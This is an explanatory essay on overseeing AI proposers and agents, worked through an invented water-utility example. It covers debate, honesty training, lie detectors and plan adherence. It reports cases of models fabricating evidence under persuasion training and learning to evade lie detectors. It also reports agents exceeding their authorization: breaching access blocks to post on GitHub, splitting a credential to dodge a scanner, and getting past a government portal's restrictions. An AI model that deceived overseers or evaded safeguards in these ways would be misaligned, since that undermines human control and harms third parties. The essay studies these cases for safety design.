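A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it. Their debates were between people and mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

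*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, which can be practically impossible. The honest debater has to dispute one range and will probably choose one where the claim is true.

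In the earlier game of counting primes, the opponent always knew which half was wrong because it was assumed to have unlimited computing power. Real critics have limited computing power, and a proposer can exploit that limit.

Plan B's proposer could use the same tactic. Suppose rainfall records show that the wells will take out more water than rain replaces, so the water table has to fall somewhere. The proposer divides the region into ten districts and presents a long calculation for each, concluding that the water table there will hardly fall. The rock is so irregular that neither side can tell which calculation is wrong. If the critic has to pick one calculation to challenge and the judge finds no error in it, the plan survives.

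### Debating probabilities instead

Prover-estimator debate changes the critic's task so that it doesn't have to find the error. Applied to the ten districts, it would work like this:

1. The proposer, here called the prover, divides its claim into parts, one for each district.
2. The critic, here called the estimator, gives probabilities that the parts are true.
3. The prover picks a part whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
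4. The prover divides that part into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. If they imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover said, the prover gains in proportion to the error and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

Suppose exactly one of the ten districts' calculations is wrong and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each calculation a 90% chance of being right, but a 0% chance that all ten are right. The prover can pick a district and say that 90% is too low. The prover will probably be correct, but the estimator's error is only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover earns very little, and the estimator has rejected its overall claim without locating the flaw.

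Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, so that number has to stay small.

However, the estimator can also defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting many of its parts. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, in which a doubt of ε about each part creates a doubt of at most ρε about the conclusion, with ρ reasonably small. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few bad studies won't change the majority, and ρ is 4. For the claim that all ten districts are safe, ρ is 10, because ten separate doubts of 1% can add up to 10%. A proposer whose wells are harmless would do better with evidence that still supports the conclusion if one or two pieces are wrong, such as several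 independent pumping tests.

The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error that the definition of stability introduced into the original main theorem. There is still little practical evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou present what they call the first end-to-end trial with trained language models and study how the incentives can go wrong even when the rewards follow the theory.

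The method also doesn't ensure that the parts cover every effect. For example, ten claims about groundwater in ten districts could all be true even if the plan drains the river.

### Giving the critic evidence about the farms

A critic that reads only Plan B's description can object that the description omits the neighbors, but the same objection applies to Plan A. To identify the affected farms, the critic needs the same drawings, survey and well register that the judge would need. To show how much those farms would lose, it also needs a forecast from the world model.

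The critic can then show the judge only the passages that matter. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show certified quotations from it to a judge who hadn't. Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that short debates didn't significantly help judges in early tests, while later ones with skilled human debaters did. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge.

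A judge of Plan B needs help finding evidence, especially if the survey runs to hundreds of pages. The critic could point out that one well is 600 meters from a farm and cite the register entry showing that the farm uses the same aquifer. If the proposer replies that a layer of clay protects the farm, the critic can cite the page of the survey that shows the clay ending 200 meters short of it. The judge then has to check only that page. Software should confirm that each quotation is genuine, since critics under training have learned to make quotations up.

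### Several critics with the same blind spot

Running more critics can find more omissions, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same ones. Suppose each of five critics has a 30% chance of finding a particular omission. If their results are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they share a blind spot, so that they all find it or all miss it, the chance is 70%, the same as with one critic.

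Real critics probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 60% of omissions are invisible to all five critics, and each critic independently finds 75% of the rest. Each critic still finds 30% of all omissions, but together they miss just over 60%, and adding more critics with the same blind spots can't bring the share missed below 60%.

More critics also raise more false alarms. If each critic independently has a 10% chance of inventing a serious flaw in a harmless plan, the chance that at least one of five does so is 41%. The judge therefore has to check each objection, not just count them.

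Critics from different developers may miss different problems, although in Zhou's tests, wrong math answers that fooled one model often fooled models from other developers too. Giving the critics different jobs may help more. One could trace where the water comes from, another could look for everyone who would lose money, and a third could compare the plan with past projects that went wrong.

The utility can measure how much its critics' findings overlap by testing them on plans with planted side effects. If two critics each find 30% of the effects, both should find about 9% of them if the critics are independent, and 30% if their blind spots are identical. The experiments described here used math problems, code, puzzles and formal proofs, and none of them ran this test. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but say their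 experiments don't test that.

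## Deciding whether honesty training is enough

If the proposer told the judge about the farms, a critic wouldn't have to find them. Developers train models to be honest, but honesty covers several properties, and a proposer can have some of them and still mislead the judge.

### Four properties of an honest proposer

| Property | Meaning | What Plan B's proposer might do without it |
|---|---|---|
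| Sincerity | It says only what it believes | Write that the wells harm nobody, although it knows about the farms |
| Accuracy | What it believes is true | Believe that the wells harm nobody, and say so |
| Candor | It doesn't mislead by choosing which facts to report or stress | Write only that the wells supply 3,000 cubic meters a day |
| Robustness | It keeps the other three under optimization pressure | Disclose the farms before training but not after |

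Sincerity alone doesn't protect the farms. In the invented water example, a sincere proposer that never saw the well register can write "Four new wells will secure the town's water through dry summers, for a net benefit of 9" and believe all of it. One that did see the register can truthfully write that the utility will gain 9 without mentioning the farms.

Selection adds to the problem even if every draft is sincere and candid. Suppose the proposer works out the groundwater effects afresh for each draft. In 95% of drafts it concludes that the farms will lose 13, and in 5% it wrongly concludes that a layer of clay protects them. Every draft reports its conclusion, so the judge rates most of them −4 and the mistaken ones 9. A mistaken draft therefore wins whenever the pool contains one, and the chance of that is 40% with best-of-10 selection and 92% with best-of-50. This is the optimizer's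 curse again, and a lie detector would find nothing because no draft contains a lie. If the utility then trains the proposer on the winners, the proposer may learn to make this mistake more often.

### Telling lies from mistakes

To measure sincerity, a designer has to know what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that created pressure to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked about the same fact three times without the pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agreed, they took those answers as the model's belief. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and the belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts.

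Ten leading models of early 2025 lied at rates ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about a current proposer. But a designer shouldn't assume that a more capable proposer is more honest.

The same method would work on plans. When the proposer isn't competing for approval, the designer could ask it whether the wells will lower the water under the farms, and compare the answer with the description. However, Ren and colleagues deliberately scored only false statements, so a description that doesn't mention the farms wouldn't count as a lie.

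*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also measured paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. One of its examples is an assistant that says a fund has historically had strong returns but leaves out its high risks. The paper used the shopping task from *RLHS* to compare small models before and after training for customers' immediate satisfaction. When one model had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed in 20.9% of cases before training, and 84.5% after, that the product had the feature. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

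Paltering also became more harmful. Before training, it was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's real utility, about the same as for unsupported claims. After training, the drop was 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unsupported claims. A designer who penalized only false or unsupported statements would therefore have missed the most damaging kind of speech. These figures are uncertain, though, because a language model did the labeling, and when people labeled the same kinds of speech, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

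### Training a model to persuade a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied how training models to persuade affects their honesty. They trained small models to play the prosecutor in 1,121 criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor could see but the juror couldn't. The juror, a larger model, gave a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

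The table shows the results on 100 other cases with a stubborn juror, who began with a 10% probability of guilt.

| | Before training | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of guilt, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in probability of guilt, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per case | About 1 | More than 6 |

In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and a surveillance video from a pub. After training, nearly every case argued to a stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of cases argued to jurors who began at 50%. Fabrication also spread to two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

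The setup made fabrication unusually easy. The juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had little reason to question the video. A judge with the evidence list could have rejected it, so the rate of six fabrications per case probably wouldn't hold for such a judge. But a judge that reads only a proposer's description is in much the same position as the juror.

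### Fabrications that the model doesn't recognize

Not all of these fabrications were lies. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, then asked all three versions whether the claims were true, given the evidence. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as fabrications, but when judging the same claims, later versions accepted more of them as true. All versions did worse when asked while arguing the case than when asked outside it.

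Training may therefore have damaged accuracy as well as sincerity. Liang and colleagues concluded otherwise about their shopping assistants, whose estimated beliefs changed much less than their claims did. Both studies inferred beliefs from a trained model's answers, which training can also distort.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on logic problems and rewarded them for unproven claims that a conclusion follows from the given facts. On one set of problems, honest answers became much rarer, but a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, built before the training, could still identify the truth. So a model's answers can get worse while its internal representation stays usable. Nobody has shown whether this was also true of the prosecutors.

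A designer shouldn't rely on the trained proposer to check its own claims. Asking the version from before the training would be better, since the earlier prosecutors recognized more of the fabrications.

### What reduced the fabrications

Wei and colleagues defined 42 persuasion tactics and classed 11 of them as misaligned, including fabrication, misrepresentation and threats. They then tried several safeguards:

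- Guidance listed the 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions.
- Clean demonstrations were 614 sets of arguments without any forbidden tactic, on which the model trained before reinforcement learning. In the best version, GPT-5.4-mini wrote them.
- Penalties subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic that an auditing model found.
- Detection training taught the prosecutor to tell fabricated claims from real evidence.

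Guidance and demonstrations helped at first, but the effect faded once reinforcement learning rewarded only the juror's belief. Sometimes a model acknowledged the prohibitions in its written reasoning but still broke them in its argument. Penalties worked better, especially when combined with the demonstrations.

| Safeguards over 200 training steps | Forbidden tactics per case (4B, 8B) | Rise in juror's belief (4B, 8B) |
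|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalties | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Guidance, demonstrations and penalties | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

With all three, the small models balanced persuasiveness and restraint about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The remaining problem was mostly distortion, because the penalties reduced threats and other coercion more than they reduced fabrication and misrepresentation. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

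Detection training made the models almost perfect at recognizing fabrications, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A proposer that can identify an unsupported claim may still make it if it is rewarded for doing so.

These results depend heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which acted as the juror, supplied the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. The prosecutors could have learned to use forbidden tactics in ways it doesn't detect. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, including some from penalized models, but they could see those verdicts, which may have swayed them. The safeguards showed similar trade-offs when a different model was the juror.

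For Plan B, the greater limitation is that the list of forbidden tactics doesn't include withholding facts. A prosecutor could withhold every fact in the defendant's favor without breaking a rule, and the list of permitted tactics included emphasizing only the positive or negative side. So a proposer trained with all these safeguards could still describe the wells without mentioning the farms.

### Rewarding a separate confession

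Another approach is to reward honesty in a separate report instead of in the main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

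In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences with those numbers, but their lengths didn't match the labels. It then wrote in its confession that it hadn't followed the instruction.

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just of the violations. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. OpenAI says almost all of the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

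The most encouraging result came from training both the main answers and the confessions against a weak judge that the model could fool. The answers got worse while their scores rose, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is easier to produce than a consistent false one. It describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation.

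*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two outputs further by switching off the honest reporter's extra parameters while the main model writes, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior.

Confessions concern a specific answer the model has just given. Asking a model how it generally behaves is much less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' direct predictions of their own behavior correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and that the predictions understated harmful behavior.

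A confession could help the invented utility if the proposer's instructions include the disclosure requirement. A proposer that knew about the farms and left them out might then admit it, but one that had never considered them would have nothing to confess.

The utility also has to be careful about how it uses the confessions. Suppose 100 drafts leave out the farms, and 95 of them come with a confession of the omission. If the utility discards those 95 and picks the highest-rated of the other five, it still gets a plan that harms the farms. It has selected for a missing confession, even though it didn't change any rewards. With 95 confessions about the same harm, it would do better to investigate every draft that uses the wells.

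### Training with a lie detector

A developer can also use a lie detector to decide which answers need careful review. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with about 65,000 examples. In one, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The truthful answer is that the app recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the deceptive answer is that there was no incident.

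The detector reads the model's internal activity. Simulated expert reviewers labeled 5% of the examples to train the detector. For the rest, a low-cost reviewer preferred lies to the truth unless the detector flagged the lies for an expert. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the truth is worth whenever t is above one-third. But when reinforcement learning used detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, because the model learned to write the kinds of lies that the detector missed instead of choosing lies at random.

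| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimization learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, so the model can't learn by trial and error which new lies succeed. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also kept the rate of lying low. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, little exploration during training, strong regularization toward an honest model, and a second monitor that isn't used for labeling.

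*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is good, but 14% is still a lot. A detector trained on a different kind of data flagged too many truthful answers to be practical. A detector trained on ordinary conversations might not work on plans, so a utility would need labeled examples of honest and dishonest plans.

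This approach also mostly fails to address omissions. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if the preceding context directly contradicted it, so a true description of the wells' output would not count as deceptive even if it left out important facts.

### How much to pay for an honest answer

The size of an honesty reward matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a model that has to say whether a program is correct. Calling a program correct earns a reward of b, because the reward function can't check that verdict. Calling it buggy earns r if the model supplies an input on which the program fails and a checker confirms the failure. If the model finds such an input with probability p, the honest answer on a buggy program earns pr on average, while falsely calling it correct earns b.

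The simplest prediction is that honesty survives if pr is greater than b. In experiments on logic problems, programs and grade-school math, honesty didn't collapse in any run that started above this threshold. It also survived in some runs that started just below the threshold, because the checker's feedback raised p during training. A random reward with the same initial average didn't have this effect.

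Suppose Plan B's proposer gets a reward of 1 for writing "no effect on neighbors," which the judge can't check. If the judge confirms 70% of the harms the proposer reports honestly, the reward for a confirmed harm has to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for honesty to be the better choice on average. But a much larger reward can backfire. When the expected reward for reporting a real bug was three times the reward for calling a program correct, two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, even though the checker could never confirm a bug in the rest. A proposer with too large a reward for confirmed harms might similarly start reporting harms that don't exist.

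### How far to rely on it

The case for relying on honesty training is that the proposer chose the well sites and may know more about their effects than any critic, so a candid proposer could warn the judge about a harm that nobody else would think to look for. Sincerity also makes its answers to direct questions more useful. The experiments suggest that developers can train for sincerity, since penalties reduced forbidden tactics and confessions improved even under a weak judge.

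However, none of these methods gives the proposer knowledge it lacks or stops selection from favoring its sincere mistakes. The rewards also covered false statements, forbidden tactics or broken instructions much more directly than omissions. Training can also improve a measure of honesty without improving honesty, as happened with the weaker lie detectors.

People could reasonably disagree about how quickly these methods will improve, especially since the results with lie detectors were better for larger models. But even a more sincere proposer won't know which wells to choose if it hasn't studied the groundwater. A proposer that has passed a good test of candor may be enough when a plan is reversible and the possible losses are small. For the invented wells, the utility also needs the independent site data and a groundwater forecast.

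### Tests to require

A designer should measure honesty again after all training and selection, using the final proposer and the winning drafts. A score from before training could be badly out of date, since 100 training steps were enough to multiply the prosecutors' fabrications. The test needs cases and an auditor that played no part in the training, because the proposer may have learned to satisfy the auditor it was trained with. It should also include a judge that is hard to persuade, because fabrication increased most with the stubborn juror.

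The honesty reward has to stay separate from the plan's rating. If the judge deducted points for a confession, the proposer would learn not to confess. Plan B still loses 13 points when the proposer reports the farms, so the honesty reward has to be large enough to make up for that loss.

The test also has to score omissions. For each planted side effect, the designer can ask the model in a separate session what the plan would do, then check the description. Suppose an invented test has 100 such effects, with these results:

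| What the model says when asked | What the description says | Number | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the harm | Reports it | 50 | None |
| Identifies the harm | Denies it | 2 | Sincerity |
| Identifies the harm | Doesn't mention it | 28 | Candor |
| Doesn't identify the harm | Doesn't report it | 20 | Accuracy |

A test that counted only lies would find 2 failures in 100, even though the judge would hear about only half of the harms. Reducing the 28 omissions requires changing what the proposer has reason to report, though some of them may be oversights. The proposer would need better information or forecasting to catch the 20 harms it missed.

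People agreed so little about paltering that they need a concrete rule for deciding when real descriptions mislead. The annotators for *AuditFraudBench* had to explain how each misleading passage misled. The utility's reviewers could do the same by naming the missing fact, citing the document that contains it, and estimating how much it changes the plan's value. For Plan B, they would cite the well register and the geological survey, and estimate the change at 13.

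## Keeping execution within the approved plan

Even if a plan's description is honest and complete, someone still has to carry the plan out. Suppose the invented water utility has approved Plan A, which reads "Repair the 40 leaks marked on the map, disinfect the repaired pipes, and return them to service." Crews often disinfect a pipe by filling it with heavily chlorinated water, which they then have to drain. The table shows two ways to do the work.

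| | Execution 1 | Execution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | All 40 leaks | All 40 leaks |
| Disinfection | The crew neutralizes the chlorine and drains the water into the sewer | The crew drains the chlorinated water into a stream above a fish farm |
| Pipes back in service | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on the fish farm | 0 | −9 |
| Real value V | +6 | −3 |

Both executions fit the text exactly, so the judge's rating of 6 applies to both, but the second is worse than doing nothing. The proposer may have assumed the crew would use the sewer, and a disclosure requirement covers the fish farm only if the proposer could foresee that a crew would use the stream. A contractor working for a fixed price has a reason to choose the stream if it is cheaper.

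The map may also be out of date by the time the crew starts digging, or the crew may not follow the text, like the contractor in the earlier example who repaired only the leaks that were cheap to reach.

### Whether agents keep to their own plans

Many AI agents write a plan and then carry it out themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on simulated household chores, software repairs and two sets of website tasks. Each model wrote a plan, kept it in view, and then chose one action at a time. Nothing forced it to follow the plan. A program matched the planned steps to the model's actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step the program could check occurred in the declared order.

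| Benchmark | Plans kept, all lengths | 4–5 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 0–3.6% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 4.2–11.3% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 5.4–32.5% |

The ranges cover the three models. The paper's abstract gives 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but one model kept only 12.1% of its plans for software repairs. The paper's text also doesn't match its table on WebArena, and some figures for long plans come from very few runs. Still, every model kept a far smaller share of its longest plans than of its short ones.

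An agent sometimes has good reason to depart from its plan. If it planned to take a tomato from the fridge but the tomato is on the countertop, it has to change course. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who independently checked 100 of the household runs agreed only 71% of the time. After allowing for chance, the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

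For the fish farm, the bigger problem is that the program allowed any number of extra actions between the planned steps. It would count both executions as following Plan A, because the crew repaired, disinfected and reconnected the pipes in the right order each time.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. In most runs, they had some version of a standard plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the result. One of the study's measures does count additions. It divides the number of kinds of work in the plan by the number in the plan, the run, or both. In the invented example, three planned kinds of work plus draining into the stream would score 3/4, but so would the same three plus an unplanned safety inspection. The measure can therefore detect an addition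 without showing whether it does harm.

DeepSeek-V3 often skipped or reordered the plan's stages but added almost nothing, while Devstral-small followed the order but added work. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

### Enforcing the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that controls the order of work, for example by splitting a task into subgoals and assigning them one by one. With DeepSeek-V4, the best version raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on household chores and from 0.36 to 0.44 on software repairs.

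The larger gain is a poor guide for the utility because it came from a version that carried out about three rival plans per task, each from a fresh start, and kept the result a judge rated best. The utility can't dig up its streets three times and keep the best attempt. When the model instead chose one style of planning for each task, the success rate was 0.72.

The study also had a language model rate household plans from 0 to 3 after reading only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The correlation between these ratings and success was never higher than 0.18, so the ratings were poor predictors of whether a plan would work when carried out. Average ratings were mostly near the maximum, however, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

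### Agents that exceeded their authorization

An agent can also break an explicit limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use. OpenAI told a model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to block outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

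OpenAI paused access to that model, added safeguards and later restored limited access. It then had similar trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra and canceled a release planned for October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and explained what it had done less reliably. It had also become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to keep working past obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

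The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests it attacked simulated targets even after being told that anything not listed was off limits. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected it was in a simulation, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

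*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep in more ordinary work. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In a typical task, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent deletes some itself. Four models exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so about as often when the extra action caused no direct harm as when it did, so a designer who looked only for harm would miss many of these cases. Telling the models to reason harder barely changed the overall rate.

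More capable models aren't always worse at staying within limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) used 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the stated limits. Claude Opus 4.8 was 10 percentage points better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the tasks when there were no limits, and 35.6 points better at respecting the limits when they applied.

These were all software agents, and a construction crew faces different incentives and penalties. The evidence applies more directly if the utility lets an AI system order materials, schedule crews or control pumps.

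### How specific the approved plan should be

The approved text should specify the choices that could change the plan's value a lot and leave the rest to the people doing the work. One way to find the important choices is to ask the judge or a critic for the worst execution that still fits the text. For Plan A, that execution is worth −3 or less, because the text doesn't rule out draining into the stream. Adding "neutralize the chlorine and drain only into the sewer" removes that possibility. Specifying the brand of pipe clamp would add length and probably change nothing.

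*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that works within this kind of approval. Before the agent can use an instrument, a person sees a card listing the samples it may touch, its objective, the number of injections it may make, and the method, and approves or denies the whole card. Software then checks every job the agent submits against the approved card, so the agent doesn't have to ask again. Checking jobs this way is easy when an instrument accepts only a few kinds of command, but much harder when the work is done by a crew who can use a shovel in almost any way.

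Sometimes nobody knows enough to write a specific plan. The crew may not know how to repair a pipe until they dig down to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorizing limited exploration first, then treating any wider access as a separate request. The utility could approve trial holes and a camera inspection first, then approve the repairs once it has the results.

### Which departures need fresh approval

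If an agent asked about every departure from the plan, people would soon stop reading the requests, and their approval would become useless. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests four features that could decide whether an agent should ask: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, and whether other people will see the result. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses categories that would suit rules for a software agent, such as reading more data than the task needs, changing things without permission, and scheduling actions for later.

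For Plan A, the invented utility might write these rules:

| The crew may decide | The crew must stop and ask |
|---|---|
| The order of the repairs | Before repairing a pipe that isn't on the map |
| How to seal each leak | Before draining water anywhere except the sewer |
| Which days to work | Before closing a road for more than two days |
| Small overruns on single repairs | Once the total overrun reaches 10% |
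| | Before doing any work after October 31 |

The rules need to be in writing because models are unreliable at deciding when to ask. All ten models that Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. So the designer can't test an executor just by asking it what it would do. But when three of the models were given explicit rules, they were right at least 97% of the time. Whether other people would see the result hardly affected the models' decisions, so the rules should explicitly cover publishing or discharging anything.

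The last rule in the table gives the approval an end date. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that a permission can stay in force after the conditions behind it have changed. Draining thousands of liters into the sewer under an approval from June might be a mistake during an October storm, so the utility could also end the approval early if heavy rain is forecast.

Judging each departure separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the crew asks for eight changes that each look minor and lower Plan A's value by 1. Approving all eight turns a plan worth 6 into one worth −2. The utility therefore needs a limit on the total effect of all changes, like the limit on total overruns. If the goal itself changes, the utility should treat the result as a new plan, as *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) does when a user changes an agent's task.

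A request to change the plan is also a description written by someone who wants it approved. It should state what the change would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists, and the judge needs the same kind of independent evidence as it did for the original plan.

The utility shouldn't penalize the executor for consulting the user. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The researchers didn't decide which agents consulted the user, so consulting may not have caused the difference.

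### Comparing the actions with the text

The comparison needs a record that the executor doesn't write, because agents' own reports leave out most of what they did. The record also has to cover every way the executor could break the rules. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that do more than the user allowed, makes this a condition of a valid test, since a check can't detect an action that nobody logged. For Plan A, photographs of the finished repairs wouldn't show what entered the stream, so the utility would need a chlorine sensor there, or at least a meter on the sewer connection to show whether the expected amount of water arrived.

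Checking actions one at a time isn't enough. In another case from OpenAI's account, a model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner detected an access credential in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two pieces, which the code rejoined when it ran, and said it was doing this to get around the scanner. Similarly, a crew could drain a little chlorinated water into the stream after each of 40 repairs and stay under a limit on each discharge.

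OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no rates. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, which failed only because it timed out.

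The comparison also has to happen early enough to be useful. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal. *Nová AI nebrala „ne“ jako odpověď. OpenAI její vydání zrušila*, a Czech news report from Refresher, says that the agent reached nonpublic files, though investigators have found no evidence that it obtained personal health data. According to the Australian government, OpenAI discovered the access in August, at least six weeks after it happened, and told the authorities on September 10.

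*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) has agents review their work much more often. They check a plan for consequential ambiguities before starting. After carrying out a plan, making 10 tool calls or working for five minutes, they review the results before reporting. A repair crew works more slowly, so the utility could check after each of the first few repairs and less often after that.

When a check finds a departure, the utility has to decide whether to undo it. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), a software agent returns to the last step that was consistent with the task, but calls a person if it has made an irreversible change or one unrelated to the task. The GitHub post shows why this exception matters, because closing the submission couldn't make other people forget the method.

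### When the approved plan is wrong

Following a plan strictly can also hurt performance. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the standard plan helped overall, but without it each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs that it reliably failed to fix with it. In the cases the researchers examined, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the models wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code to pass it. Some of the fixes made without a plan may have been solutions the models remembered from training. Leaving a stage out of the plan could do more damage than giving no plan.

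Enforcing a fixed plan similarly reduced task completion in the study by Oota and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4 completed 56% of household chores when it had to follow a fixed plan, 63% when it could revise the rest of the plan after each step, and 84% when it divided the chore into subgoals. Unplanned work can also be useful. For example, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found unplanned software tests in successful runs.

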